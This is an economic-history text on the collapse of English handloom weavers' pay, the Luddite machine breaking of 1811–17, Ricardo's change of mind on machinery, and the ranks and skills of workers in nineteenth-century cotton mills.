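Wood also estimated how many people did each kind of work, so it is possible to see what happened to the industry as a whole. In 1806 there were 184,000 handloom weavers and 90,000 factory workers, and their average pay was (184 × 240 + 90 × 121) ÷ 274, or about 200d a week. In 1820 there were 240,000 and 126,000, and the average was (240 × 99 + 126 × 124) ÷ 366, or about 108d. (Acemoglu and Johnson's text puts the 1820 workforce at 336,000, but the two groups add up to 366,000, and only that total gives 108d.)

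Average pay fell by 93d between 1806 and 1820, almost entirely because pay within jobs fell, rather than because weavers moved into worse-paid factory work. Handloom weavers made up 67% of the workforce in 1806 and 66% in 1820. If everybody's pay had stayed at its 1806 level and only the mix of jobs had changed, the average would have fallen by about 2d. If the mix had stayed the same and only pay had changed, it would have fallen by about 94d. Factory pay hardly changed, so almost the whole loss fell on people who were still weaving on handlooms.

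Food and other goods cost a little more in 1820 than in 1806, so real wages fell slightly further than money wages. A parliamentary committee of 1835 worked out how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly earnings would buy. The average across the four foods fell from 281 lb in 1797–1804 to 103 lb in 1818–25.

These figures are less precise than they look. In *Wages* (2011), another chapter of his book, Bythell warns that piece rates are a poor guide to earnings because output varied enormously from one weaver to the next. Hickson, a commissioner who investigated the trade in the 1830s, also complained that weavers who wanted government help had no reason to mention their other income. Wood himself thought it would take "very sound evidence" to show that pay in the industry had dropped by more than half in 25 years, according to a passage quoted in the World Socialist Movement's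 *Working-class “Progress” in Lancashire*. His figure for 1806 relied on reports from places such as Bolton and Wigton, where weavers earned 21s or 22s, and Glasgow, where they earned 17s 8d.

Estimates besides Wood's average also show a steep fall in earnings. A family of six weaving near Colne in east Lancashire earned an estimated 52s a week in 1814 and about 23s in 1820, a drop of more than half. The fall is even larger per hour worked. Weavers had a reputation for working four days a week in the good years, but by the 1830s witnesses described them working fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week.

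### Why pay fell before the looms came

Allen's revised paper sets the number of handloom weavers beside the number of power looms:

| Year | Cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms (rounded) | Cotton handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 0% | Hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812–13 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,000 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 109,000 | 188,000 |
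| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1850 | 97% | 250,000 | 43,000 |

On Wood's series, handloom weavers' weekly wages fell by 165d between 1806 and 1830, and 141d of that fall came by 1820, when handlooms still made nine-tenths of cotton cloth. But Acemoglu and Johnson treat the collapse as a case of automation, connecting it with the growing use of power looms in the 1810s, and suggest that it helped to change the economist David Ricardo's mind about machinery. Their own figures make this hard to accept for the years before 1820, when power-loom mills employed about 11,000 people. Employers may well have used the threat of power looms to lower wages, but 14,000 machines could not have set the price of cloth that 240,000 people were making by hand.

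An older account, *The Industrial Revolution*, denies that machinery caused the early distress, since the power loom was "still in its infancy" when 10,000 weavers went on strike in 1813. It argues instead that hand weaving was so cheap that it delayed the power loom. Allen's reasoning implies the same. If a labourer's wage raised the break-even speed to 64 picks, the lower pay of 1820 must have raised it further, which may partly explain why the machines spread so slowly until Roberts's faster loom appeared in 1822.

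Easy entry into the trade is a better explanation. High pay drew in tens of thousands of people, and little stood in their way. Becoming an employer was nearly as easy. In 1808 a witness called Ainsworth told Parliament that newcomers around Bolton were selling cloth at a loss, and that three, four or five of them might go bankrupt in a year. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes him as saying that established manufacturers then had to cut wages to match. Hickson thought that wage cuts usually began with weavers who had no work. A reduction, he wrote, "is never the act of a prosperous manufacturer" (*The Industrial Revolution*). An idle weaver offered to work for less, which tempted a manufacturer to make cloth that nobody had ordered, and the extra cloth lowered the price for everyone else.

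Because weavers were paid by the piece, they worked longer hours when the rate fell to keep up their income, which put still more cloth on the market. In 1808 they asked Parliament for a minimum wage, which some employers supported, but Parliament refused. The strike of 1813 ended with strikers in prison, because organising a strike was a crime.

Easy entry doesn't fully explain how far weavers' pay fell. People would have stopped taking up weaving once it paid no better than other work, so easy entry alone should have brought weavers back down to a labourer's wage and no lower. But a weaver earned 99d a week in 1820, while a builder's labourer in the 1820s earned about 27d a day, or 162d for a full week. The gap is partly because many weavers were women and children, but Allen finds that adult male weavers fell behind labourers too. Weavers' total earnings also fell, so they weren't simply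 sharing a fixed sum among more people. Multiplying Wood's pay by his headcounts gives a total of £184,000 a week in 1806 and £99,000 in 1820, even though the number of weavers grew by 30%.

So the demand for their work must have weakened as well. The end of the long war with France in 1815 may explain part of the decline, but it can't have started it. Piece rates for muslin, a light cotton, were already falling at Bolton after 1800, and Radcliffe's memoir, which Fordham University also reprints, dates the end of the trade's "golden age" to 1803. Wood's industry average for 1815 was 150d, which implies that handloom weavers were getting about 165d if factory pay was still near 120d. On that estimate, slightly more than half of the fall between 1806 and 1820 had happened by 1815. The family near Colne had their steepest recorded fall between 1814 and 1817, from 52s a week to about 34s in 1815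 and then 24s, and the slump was general enough to explain this without a new machine.

A weaver's income fell when the gap between cloth and yarn prices narrowed, but not when cloth became cheaper only because yarn had. That gap was mostly his own pay, so a narrower gap could mean either that low cloth prices had forced wages down or that weavers' willingness to work for less had brought prices down. Allen concludes that falling cloth prices drove the weavers to subsistence, and the income formula seems to support this, but he also calls high prices and high wages two sides of the same coin. For the years before 1820, there is more evidence that weavers' pay fell because there were too many people and too few other jobs.

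The power loom mattered much more after 1820. The number of power looms rose sevenfold in twelve years, with the biggest increases in 1824 and 1825. Earlier slumps had ended in at least a partial recovery, and the Colne family was back to about 28s a week in 1821. After the crash of 1825–26, it did not make more than 15s a week in any year up to 1833. Mills were by then making around half of all cotton cloth, and they could expand whenever trade picked up, which would have kept the hand weaver's price down even in good years.

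Historians disagree about when the power loom became clearly cheaper than hand weaving. Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that hand weaving could still compete in the mid-1830s and stopped being competitive only in the 1840s, when better steam engines cut the cost of power. John Lyons, whose doctoral research supplied most of the costs in Allen's model, objected that von Tunzelmann had assumed one power loom per weaver when the normal number was two. Allen sides with Lyons, adding that at the speeds of the mid-1830s the power loom would have been cheaper with either number. Yet *The Industrial Revolution* reports that as late as 1840 employers saved hardly anything by using machines for the cheapest cloth. Both views could be right, because hand weavers stayed competitive in cheap cloth by accepting lower and lower pay for it.

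How handloom weavers fared depended on where they worked as well as on competition from machines. Some spinning mills ran sheds of handlooms beside their machinery, and by 1840, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, the people in these sheds "had little to complain of". The weavers in distress were those who took yarn home. They lost hours or days waiting for a foreman to see them, and their employers could not check the work in progress. Working at home had given weavers control over their time, but it now put them at a disadvantage even against others using the same tools.

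### Why people stayed

Handloom weavers earned less than factory workers from soon after 1815, yet there were still around 240,000 of them in 1831. Bythell argues that they had few other jobs to go to until factory work expanded in the 1820s. This fits the numbers better than the historian David Landes's view that they were too obstinate to exchange their independence for the discipline of the mill, though some surely felt that way. Cotton mills added only 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, and when weaving sheds did begin to multiply, their owners mainly wanted women and children.

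Geography made it harder for weavers to leave the trade. In many Lancashire villages and small towns most people worked at the loom, as Bythell notes in *The problem of poverty* (2011), so there was little other work nearby. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*, a study of the 1826 rising in east Lancashire, estimates that about 60,000 of the area's 150,000 people were handloom weavers. In the depression of 1825–27 perhaps half to three-quarters of them had too little work or none, and those with work earned between 5s and 8s a week.

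Parish relief and private charity kept the weavers alive. Many had relied on the parish to top up their earnings even in the better years around 1820. In 1826 Lord Liverpool's government refused to add relief of its own, arguing that employers would respond by paying less. The argument was callous during a famine-like winter and spring, but the problem was real, because relief that topped up low wages also allowed weavers to keep working for those wages.

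E. P. Thompson argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that the number of handloom weavers fell mostly because weavers died, some of them early from poverty, and nobody new took up the trade. The Open University study agrees that some died early but notes that few researchers have looked for the data. Wood's headcounts, reproduced by Acemoglu and Johnson, fall from 213,000 in 1833 to 53,000 in 1847, which suggests that deaths cannot account for the whole decline. If one weaver in forty had died each year and nobody had joined, about 150,000 would have been left. Even at one in twenty, a very high rate, there would have been more than 100,000. At least 50,000 people, and probably more, must have given up handloom weaving while still alive. Cotton mills added 69,000 jobs over the same fourteen years, but many went to people who had never been weavers.

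## Machine breaking and the early argument over machinery, 1811–1867

Between March 1811 and April 1817, bands of textile workers in the English Midlands and North responded to these losses by breaking machines and threatening their owners, mostly before May 1812. They signed their letters with the name Ned Ludd. In the usual story, Ludd was an apprentice stocking knitter who flattened his knitting machine with a hammer after his master told him to "square his needles", which meant adjusting the machine.

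"Luddite" has come to mean somebody who hates technology. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, blames Victorian admirers of industry for this, and his evidence supports him, because the Luddites came from three trades with different grievances. All three trades were in the same slump. Britain's blockade of Napoleonic Europe had led the United States to close its ports to British ships, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, so work was scarce and food was expensive.

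### Who broke what, and why

The first Luddites were framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire. They made stockings and lace on the stocking frame, a hand-worked knitting machine invented more than two hundred years earlier. Merchants called hosiers gave out the work and paid by the piece. Most knitters rented their frames and owed the rent whether or not they had work.

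Their main quarrel was over a cheap kind of stocking. Knitters made a good stocking to shape, in one piece. On a wide frame they could make a flat sheet of fabric, from which somebody cut out stockings and sewed them up the back. These "cut-ups" took less skill and paid less, and hosiers could give the work to women and barely trained apprentices. Knitters had long used wide frames for pantaloons without complaint. A writer in the *Nottingham Review* explained in December 1811 that men were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the shoddy goods made on them would ruin the trade. (Anger at cut-ups was not new: Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*, a history of the East Midlands trade, dates the first reaction to 1776.)

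The knitters also objected to employers who paid in goods instead of money, to "colts", workers who had not served a seven-year apprenticeship, and to outsiders who bought frames as an investment and drew too many people into the trade. They believed that a royal charter from the reign of Charles II entitled them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods.

Their targets mostly fit these complaints. Early in 1811 knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without ruining them. In March they smashed about fifty frames. Two weeks later the hosiers recommended a return to the old prices, but the attacks resumed in the autumn when that agreement broke down. At Bulwell in November the attackers destroyed a hosier's wide frames and his furniture but spared his ordinary frames. They also broke some frames because women worked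 them, so they were partly defending skilled work against women. According to Horn (2005), *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, they destroyed about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames.

The Yorkshire Luddites fought against machines. Most were croppers, the local name for shearmen, who finished woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill raised the nap of the cloth and the shearing frame cut it, so together the two machines could abolish the craft. According to Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites* (2004), the frames could not match the quality of hand cropping, but they needed much less skill. The croppers had already asked Parliament to keep the old laws restricting gig mills, but Parliament repealed them in 1809.

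In February 1812 croppers began attacking small workshops around Huddersfield. James Brook of Honley had taken his new shearing frame apart for fear of them, but they smashed it anyway and left his hand shears alone. By early April most small masters in the area had given up their frames or lost them, but the big mills still used theirs and could undercut everyone else. An attack on William Cartwright's fortified mill at Rawfolds failed, and two of the attackers died. Later that month gunmen murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

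In Lancashire and Cheshire, cotton weavers led the attacks on power looms. Crowds of thousands gathered in daylight, often during food riots. At Middleton on 20 April, defenders of Daniel Burton's mill killed five people. The crowd came back the next day and destroyed his house, and his firm announced that it would stop using its looms. On 24 April, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 power looms. Power looms were still too few to explain the weavers' falling pay, so the crowds were attacking a threat to their future more than the cause of their distress.

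Neighbours in all three regions kept silent, and some took part. Neither of the men killed at Rawfolds was a cropper, and the dead at Middleton included two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier.

### Machine breaking as wage bargaining

Much machine breaking was a way of negotiating over pay, as Hobsbawm argued in *The machine breakers* (1952), where he called it "collective bargaining by riot". A strike works only if people stay out, and workers scattered across dozens of villages with no strike fund could not easily ensure that. If they broke the frames, nobody could work them. This also damaged the employer's capital, which was spread across the countryside in other people's cottages.

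His best evidence is a letter that the town clerk of Nottingham wrote in 1814. Framework knitters were on strike against a firm whose workers mostly owned their frames, so stopping work was enough. Most firms rented frames to their knitters, which gave the firms control over them, and the clerk thought that breaking frames was probably the best weapon against those firms. Workers had used this method before. In the 1740s, Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery and won a sizeable pay rise, though they had nothing against the machinery itself.

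Hobsbawm accepted that the shearmen, the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830, and perhaps the weavers who attacked power looms in 1826 were fighting the machines themselves. But he thought such resistance was rarer and more selective than legend suggests. Lancashire rioters in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which fitted in a cottage, and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories.

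Randall accepts the bargaining account for the knitters, who mixed attacks with petitions, public addresses and talks with the hosiers, but he objects to historians who extend it to all the Luddites. Bargaining requires an employer who will listen, and by 1812 the large Yorkshire mill owners would not. The Lancashire crowds looked to him more like a rebellion. E. P. Thompson went further and saw Luddism as close to a revolutionary movement. J. R. Dinwiddy later found that industrial and political protest became entangled in the North, but only in the later stages of Luddism, and not in the East Midlands.

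*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), a statistical study of the Swing riots on farms in the 1830s, adds support for the view that machines themselves could cause unrest. Farmers may have bought threshing machines in places that were already troubled, so simply comparing parishes with and without them could mislead. The study instead uses the share of heavy soil in each parish to predict where farmers would adopt the machines. It finds that the machines were an important cause of rioting, though the effect was weaker where people could find other work. The method assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines, which is hard to be sure of. Even if that is true, the result concerns farm labourers, whom Hobsbawm had already treated as an exception, so it does not contradict his account of the knitters.

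Machine breaking sometimes worked for a while. In Wiltshire, where shearmen had rioted in 1802, the gig mill did not return until after 1815, and threshing machines never came back on the old scale after 1830. Hobsbawm admits that nobody can tell how much of this was due to the workers and how much to employers who had never wanted the machines. Many small masters disliked the machines because they favoured larger rivals. The Lancashire weavers won no general concession on the power loom.

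### The government's answer

The government sent more soldiers against the Luddites than the Duke of Wellington had taken to Portugal and Spain in 1808. Horn and Hobsbawm put the number at 12,000, while Randall cites an estimate of about 35,000. The larger figure includes local militia; the regular troops under the three main commanders numbered about 13,000.

In February 1812 ministers introduced a bill to make frame breaking punishable by death. An Act of 1788 already allowed courts to transport frame breakers overseas for up to fourteen years, but it had not stopped them. The poet Lord Byron spoke against the bill in the House of Lords, but it was law by early March. The town clerk of Nottingham had warned that his informants would stop talking if their evidence could hang a man, and Randall thinks the Act frightened people but was useless for prosecuting them. Courts hanged more than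 thirty Luddites in 1812–13. According to Smith's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, seventeen of them died at York in January 1813 for the attack on a mill and the murder of Horsfall. Binfield thinks spies and soldiers helped end the movement, as did cheaper food, some wage concessions, and the end of the trade blockade.

Parliament also took away the legal protections that workers had been trying to enforce. The framework knitters collected over 10,000 signatures in a few days for a bill to regulate their trade, but the Lords rejected it in July 1812. In 1814 Parliament repealed the apprenticeship rules of 1563, as Lord Mansfield had suggested in 1759. This removed the remaining legal force behind limits on entering a trade.

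Workers could not lawfully make up for this by organising. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned them from joining together to raise wages or shorten hours. Masters were also forbidden to combine to cut wages, but a parliamentary committee reported in 1824 that it had heard of no master punished for doing so, while many workmen had gone to prison. Parliament repealed the Acts that year. *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, on the Marxists Internet Archive, reprints the committee's resolutions.

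Horn argues that this repression partly explains why Britain mechanised sooner than France. French manufacturers had seen workers destroy machines in 1789, during the Revolution, and were wary of provoking them again, while British manufacturers could count on the army. After a crowd broke up James Hargreaves's jenny, he moved to Nottinghamshire and started again. Horn calls this interpretation provisional, and there are rival explanations based on wages and coal.

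### Ricardo changes his mind

While Parliament was still considering the knitters' bill, their leader wrote that they had "only Dr Smith's Disciples to contend with", meaning followers of the economist Adam Smith. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the next generation, came to think the workers' argument had some merit.

Ricardo had long believed that machinery benefited everybody. He reasoned that if a machine let the same number of people make four times as many stockings, and the public bought only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. But their employer would still have the capital that used to pay them, and would use it to hire people to make something else. In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He withdrew this opinion in 1821, in a new chapter, "On Machinery", in the third edition of *On the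 Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

Ricardo had assumed that when a country's net income (profits and rents) rose, its gross income, which also includes wages, must rise too. He gave an example in which it does not. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities, which go to his workers as wages. In a normal year they produce £15,000 worth of necessities. He takes £2,000 as profit, a return of 10%, and has £13,000 left for the next year's wages. One year, he sets half of his workers to building a machine.

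| | Normal year | Year of building the machine | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | None | £7,500 | None |
| Profit taken | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

The capitalist still has £20,000, made up of £7,000 in buildings and tools, a machine worth £7,500 and £5,500 in necessities, and his profit is still £2,000. But he can now pay only 42% as much in wages. If each worker cost him £26 a year, he would go from employing 500 people to about 210. With the machine, those 210 produce just enough each year to cover their wages and his profit, so he has no need to rehire the others. He gains because the machine makes goods cheaper, so his £2,000 buys more.

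In Ricardo's example, the workers lose their jobs because the capitalist built the machine with resources that would otherwise have fed them. The example assumes that wages are fixed. If the dismissed workers had accepted lower pay, £5,500 would have employed more of them, but they would have lived more poorly. They are worse off either way, and Ricardo concluded that the workers' dislike of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

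Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but inventions came gradually, and employers mostly paid for machines out of new savings rather than by cutting wages. Cheaper goods would also help capitalists save more, and they would eventually use the savings to hire more people. If the machine raised output enough, nobody need lose work. A country that rejected machines would drive its capital abroad, where it would employ no British workers. Still, he expected the demand for labour to grow more slowly than capital, because rising wages would push employers towards machines.

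Senior later narrowed the argument in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), allowing only two cases in which machinery could lower the general level of wages. One was Ricardo's, where workers build machines instead of making goods for other workers. The other was a machine that consumes more of the goods workers need than it produces. Ricardo had given a similar case, a farmer who feeds horses with food that used to support fifty men. Marx, in *Theories of Surplus Value*, admired Ricardo for saying bluntly that a capitalist succeeds if his surplus grows, even when total output shrinks.

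It is uncertain why Ricardo changed his mind. Several historians of economics have noticed that his argument closely resembles one John Barton made in an 1817 pamphlet on the condition of labourers. But Ricardo rejected Barton's reasoning in a letter that year, so Acemoglu and Johnson think events are more likely to have changed his mind. He sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief from 1819, and the handloom weavers' distress was well known. In the Peterloo Massacre of August 1819, soldiers broke up a huge demonstration in Manchester for political reform, a cause many weavers supported.

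Neither explanation is complete. Ricardo made his confident statement to the Commons in December 1819, four months after Peterloo, so the massacre did not change his mind at once. His chapter does not mention power looms or weavers, and his wage-fund argument does not describe what had happened to the weavers, since few employers had yet moved capital from hand weaving into machines. The weavers' troubles may have led him to reconsider the question, but his answer is much closer to Barton's. Acemoglu and Johnson note that the economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues put more weight on Ricardo's qualifications and take him to mean that machinery would raise the demand for labour in the long run.

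### What happens to the worker's skill

Ricardo considered how machinery affected jobs and wages, but not what kind of work it left for people to do. Charles Babbage, a mathematician who designed mechanical calculators, took up that question in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Adam Smith had explained that dividing a job into steps makes workers faster. Babbage added that it also makes their labour cheaper, because the employer can pay for only the skill each step needs.

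Charles Babbage's example was pin-making. Ten people shared the work, at daily wages from 4½d for a boy to 6s for the man who coated the pins with tin. Together they spent about 7.7 hours on a pound of pins, and their labour cost about 12.6d. One person making the whole pound would have needed the skill of the best-paid man. At that man's wage of 6s for a twelve-hour day, or 6d an hour, the labour would have cost about 46d, even if he also took only 7.7 hours.

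Babbage thought that the same principle applied to mental work. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of an enormous set of mathematical tables. A handful of leading mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people with good mathematics used them to calculate starting values, and sixty to eighty others did the additions and subtractions, which were all the arithmetic most of them knew. Dividing work like this needs no machine, and it widens differences in pay, because the most skilled people do only the hardest part and everyone else does work that is easier to learn. It also separates out the part that a machine could do most easily. Babbage hoped his calculator would replace the people doing the sums.

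Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired the factory system, thought that machines were making this careful grading of workers out of date. In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) he argued that the aim of improving machinery was always to do without human labour or to make it cheaper, by replacing men with women and children, and trained craftsmen with ordinary labourers. He thought manufacturers should give any step that needed a skilled hand to a machine that a child could mind. His favourite example was the self-acting mule, which moved its own carriage and wound its own yarn. He reported that a mill owner near Stockport expected the mule to let him dismiss nearly forty male spinners, each paid about 25s a week, saving £50 a week. Ure wrote in defence of the mill owners and welcomed the prospect of ending skilled men's power to strike, but mule spinners kept their position for much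 longer than he expected.

Karl Marx used both writers in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). A craftsman's skill lies largely in how he handles his tool. Once a machine holds the tool, Marx argued, the skill passes into the machine, and the worker is left to feed it, watch it and correct its mistakes. In a spinning mill, for instance, the worker joins broken threads. Almost anyone can learn to do this quickly, so the employer can easily replace the worker. The knowledge is now in the design of the machine, which engineers understand and the employer owns. Marx therefore expected a small group of engineers and mechanics to stand above a mass of machine minders who differed mainly in age and sex.

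On this account, workers can lose control over their work even when their pay does not fall, which neither Babbage's calculations nor Ure's wage bill would show. Marx blamed this on the ownership of the machines rather than the machines themselves, and he thought workers had needed time and experience to learn the difference. That is unfair to the framework knitters, who already knew in 1811 which frames to break and which to leave alone.

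## Who gained and lost standing in the textile factory, 1790–1900

By the mid-1840s most people who made cotton cloth in Britain worked in mills. Acemoglu and Johnson describe early factories with several hundred workers and a few that soon had 1,000 to 1,500. Pay and authority differed as sharply between mill jobs as they had in the wool trade at Sudbury in 1767. Several of the better jobs had not existed two generations earlier, and most of the people who got them had not lost work at home.

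### The ranks in a cotton mill

The table ranks the main jobs in a Lancashire cotton mill around 1840. The order of the top three varied from mill to mill.

| Work | Weekly pay | Control over the work | Social standing | Difficulty of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooker (foreman) | Among the highest on the mill floor | High, over other people's work as well as his own | High inside the mill | High; promotion by the owner or manager |
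| Mechanic or millwright | A skilled craftsman's wage | High; chose his own method | High inside and outside the mill | High; usually an apprenticeship |
| Mule spinner | About 25s for a man near Stockport in the 1830s | High over his assistants, but the mill set his hours | High among workers | High; years as an assistant, then a wait for a vacancy |
| Spinner's assistant (piecer) | Less than half a spinner's pay | Very little | Low, with some hope of promotion | Low |
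| Power-loom weaver | About 11s in 1818 | Little | Low among men, higher among working women | Low, though it took months to become quick |
| Child cleaner | A few shillings at most | None | Lowest | Very low |

Overlookers owed their position to the factory, where an owner could have people watched as they worked. In the weaving sheds, the overlooker also maintained the looms. Owners often paid him a percentage of what his weavers earned, so he had a reason to push them to work harder.

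Mechanics probably gained the most, because somebody had to build and maintain every new machine. Millwrights had built waterwheels and corn mills long before cotton mills existed, and the factories brought them far more work. Foreign manufacturers wanted them too, and British law forbade skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824. But mechanics also had to defend their rank. In 1851 skilled engineers at Hibbert and Platt, an Oldham firm that made textile machinery, objected to labourers working its metal-cutting machines. The dispute grew into a lockout across Lancashire and London in 1852, and the engineers' union lost.

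Most power-loom weavers were women and girls. They earned much less than mule spinners but were well paid compared with other women workers, especially after weavers and employers in Blackburn agreed a list of piece rates in 1853. Under such lists, men and women were paid the same rate for the same cloth, as happened in few other British trades. Women still had little chance of promotion, since the overlookers were men. Mule spinners also kept women out of their trade, and a national spinners' union formed in 1829 admitted only men.

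Children cleaned under the moving machines and joined broken threads. An Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited the hours of those under thirteen. Managers regarded a childhood in the mill as training, and young people who had grown up there earned more than newcomers of the same age. Most adult factory workers had started as children. Mill work therefore took longer to learn than one would guess from the learners' low pay, but because they learned it as children, nobody called it an apprenticeship.

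### The self-acting mule

Deskilling means redesigning work so that people with less training can do it. The self-acting mule was openly intended to deskill the work of the best-organised workers in the mill.

On the mules of the 1820s, steam power drew the carriage out and twisted the threads, but the spinner did the return by hand. He turned the spindles back a little to free the yarn, lowered a wire to guide it, and pushed the carriage in while winding the yarn on at an even tension. This took strength and a practised touch. One man with his piecers worked a pair of mules that faced each other, so a strike by a few dozen spinners could stop a whole mill. During a strike in the mid-1820s, a group of mill owners asked Richard Roberts, the Manchester engineer who had improved the power loom, for a mule that would need no spinner. In 1825 he patented one that made the return by itself, and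 in 1830 he patented a better version.

The new mule spread first in coarse and medium yarns, and fine spinners kept the older mules for decades longer. Where mills adopted it, a man was usually still in charge, contrary to Ure's prediction. People now called him a minder, but he kept his assistants, his piece rate and most of his advantage in pay over other workers. By the end of the century the cotton spinners had one of the strongest unions in Britain.

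William Lazonick, an economic historian, attributed this in 1979 to how British mills organised work. The spinner earned a piece rate on everything his mules produced and paid his piecers a fixed wage out of it. He also recruited, trained and supervised the piecers, so the mill owner needed fewer overlookers. An owner who replaced the spinners with cheaper workers would have had to build a new system of supervision, and would probably have faced a strike while competitors took his customers. Few of Lancashire's hundreds of firms could afford that.

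According to Huberman's *Escape from the Market*, Lancashire wages moved quickly with the state of trade early in the nineteenth century, but within two generations many firms were paying fixed rates and keeping the same workers for longer. Owners and workers both came to regard this as fair. Huberman attributes the change to the difficulty of watching spinners in a large mill. An owner who could not tell whether a man was working hard could pay him more than he would get elsewhere, which gave him a reason to work well and stay. When trade collapsed in the 1840s, these firms put everyone on shorter hours and kept the rate the same. Small firms, where the master could see everyone, had less reason to pay extra.

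Huberman's account explains the early years better. Sidney and Beatrice Webb, the first historians of British trade unions, thought that the spinners' unions before 1850 were short-lived and had limited influence, though later historians have found more continuity. If the Webbs were right, union strength can't explain why spinners survived the first twenty years of the self-acting mule. Union strength is a much better explanation of how they kept their rank later in the century.

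Another possible explanation is that the self-acting mule never did what Ure thought it did. Mary Freifeld argued in 1986 that it still needed a skilled operator. The winding mechanism required continual adjustment as the package of yarn grew, and cotton behaves differently on a damp day. Skill is certainly part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. In the west of Scotland, where employers defeated the spinners' union in 1837, women came to mind self-acting mules. American mills moved much of their spinning to the ring frame, a descendant of Arkwright's water frame that young women could tend. Mills had also preferred men for their strength, but that reason disappeared once the machine moved its own carriage. Lancashire men kept the job largely because they already had it, and because the mills relied on them to manage the assistants.

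Under this arrangement, experienced piecers could do most of a minder's work, and many were grown men, but they earned less than half as much while they waited for a vacancy. Suppose that a minder kept his mules for thirty years and that each senior piecer waited ten years. Only one in three senior piecers could then be promoted, and the other two would have to leave the trade in their twenties or thirties with a skill that nobody else wanted. Spinners' pay depended partly on their skill and partly on keeping the number of spinners low.

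Elbaum and Lazonick traced Britain's economic decline in the twentieth century to rigid arrangements that had formed by the end of the nineteenth. In *Industrial Relations and Technical Change*, Procter and Toms (2000) examine that argument for the Lancashire cotton industry, looking at its profits, wages and costs between 1880 and 1914.

### Control over the working day

Even a spinner at the top of the mill's pay scale had little control over his working day. In 1823 striking spinners at Tyldesley, near Manchester, published a list of the fines in their mill. A spinner was fined a shilling for opening his window or for whistling at work, which was 4% of a weekly wage of 25s. The strikers had reason to print the harshest rules, but fines for lateness and talking were common in early mills, and handloom weavers working at home had faced nothing like them.

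E. P. Thompson made this loss of independence central to his history of the English working class. He accepted that statistical averages and people's experience can move in opposite directions, so a family might eat slightly better and still feel, with good reason, that its life had become worse. In Acemoglu and Johnson's summary of his case, workers went into factories because their other sources of income had failed, and there they worked long, monotonous hours under close supervision. The law stopped them from bargaining together, so they could not win higher wages to compensate for what they had lost. If workers had been free to refuse, an unpleasant mill would have had to offer higher wages than a pleasant one.

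Thompson's argument fits the handloom weavers of 1800 much better than those of 1835, who could choose their hours only in theory because their piece rates were so low. It also fits men better than women. A husband or father had supervised some of the women who spun at home, and those who moved to a mill got higher pay in return for the freedom they lost.

Thompson depended heavily on people who had testified or protested, which girls in carding rooms seldom did. Economists have had little evidence of their own to compare with this testimony. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, criticise economics for neglecting, until very recently, features of a job such as how much effort it demands and how much control the worker has. Benjamin Schneider, the historian of hand spinning, tried to fill this gap in 2025 by publishing a set of indicators for the quality of past jobs.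 These make it possible to compare jobs that left few complaints behind with jobs, such as handloom weaving, that left many.

Indicators can't settle whether the factory made work worse overall, because any single score for a mill woman's job would depend on how many shillings somebody thought an hour of freedom was worth. Combining the four measures used here would require the same kind of judgement, which is a good reason to keep them separate.

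### How long it took to learn a power loom

A worker with no control over her hours can still be highly skilled. Ure and Marx both doubted that minding a machine took much skill, and the best test of their view comes from the power-loom weavers in the mill town of Lowell, Massachusetts. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) uses payroll records from one 144-loom weaving room at the Lawrence Company, which show each weaver's monthly output from December 1833 to December 1855.

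A power loom wove by itself until something went wrong or the yarn in its shuttle ran out. By Bessen's estimates, the yarn lasted about 960 picks (passes of the shuttle), or a little over seven minutes at 130 picks a minute. A weaver with two looms had to change a shuttle about every four minutes, and a weaver with three looms about every two and a half. Between changes she mended broken threads and watched for faults that could ruin the cloth. A beginner might keep her looms running for only a fifth of the time.

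Bessen expresses the share of time that a loom runs, u, as

u = 1 / (1 + s × Σ (T + I) / R)

where s is the loom's speed in picks a minute. The sum covers each kind of stoppage: T is the minutes it takes to fix, I the minutes that the loom stands idle before the weaver gets to it, and R the number of picks between one such stoppage and the next. Consider just three kinds of stoppage, using his estimates. An empty shuttle takes 0.2 minutes to replace, a broken weft thread takes the same time and happens every 3,600 picks, and a broken warp thread takes a minute and happens every 6,000. If the weaver always reaches the loom at once, it runs for about 95% of the time. If she takes a minute to notice and get there, it runs for about 80%. Much of her skill lay in shortening that minute, which became harder with every extra loom.

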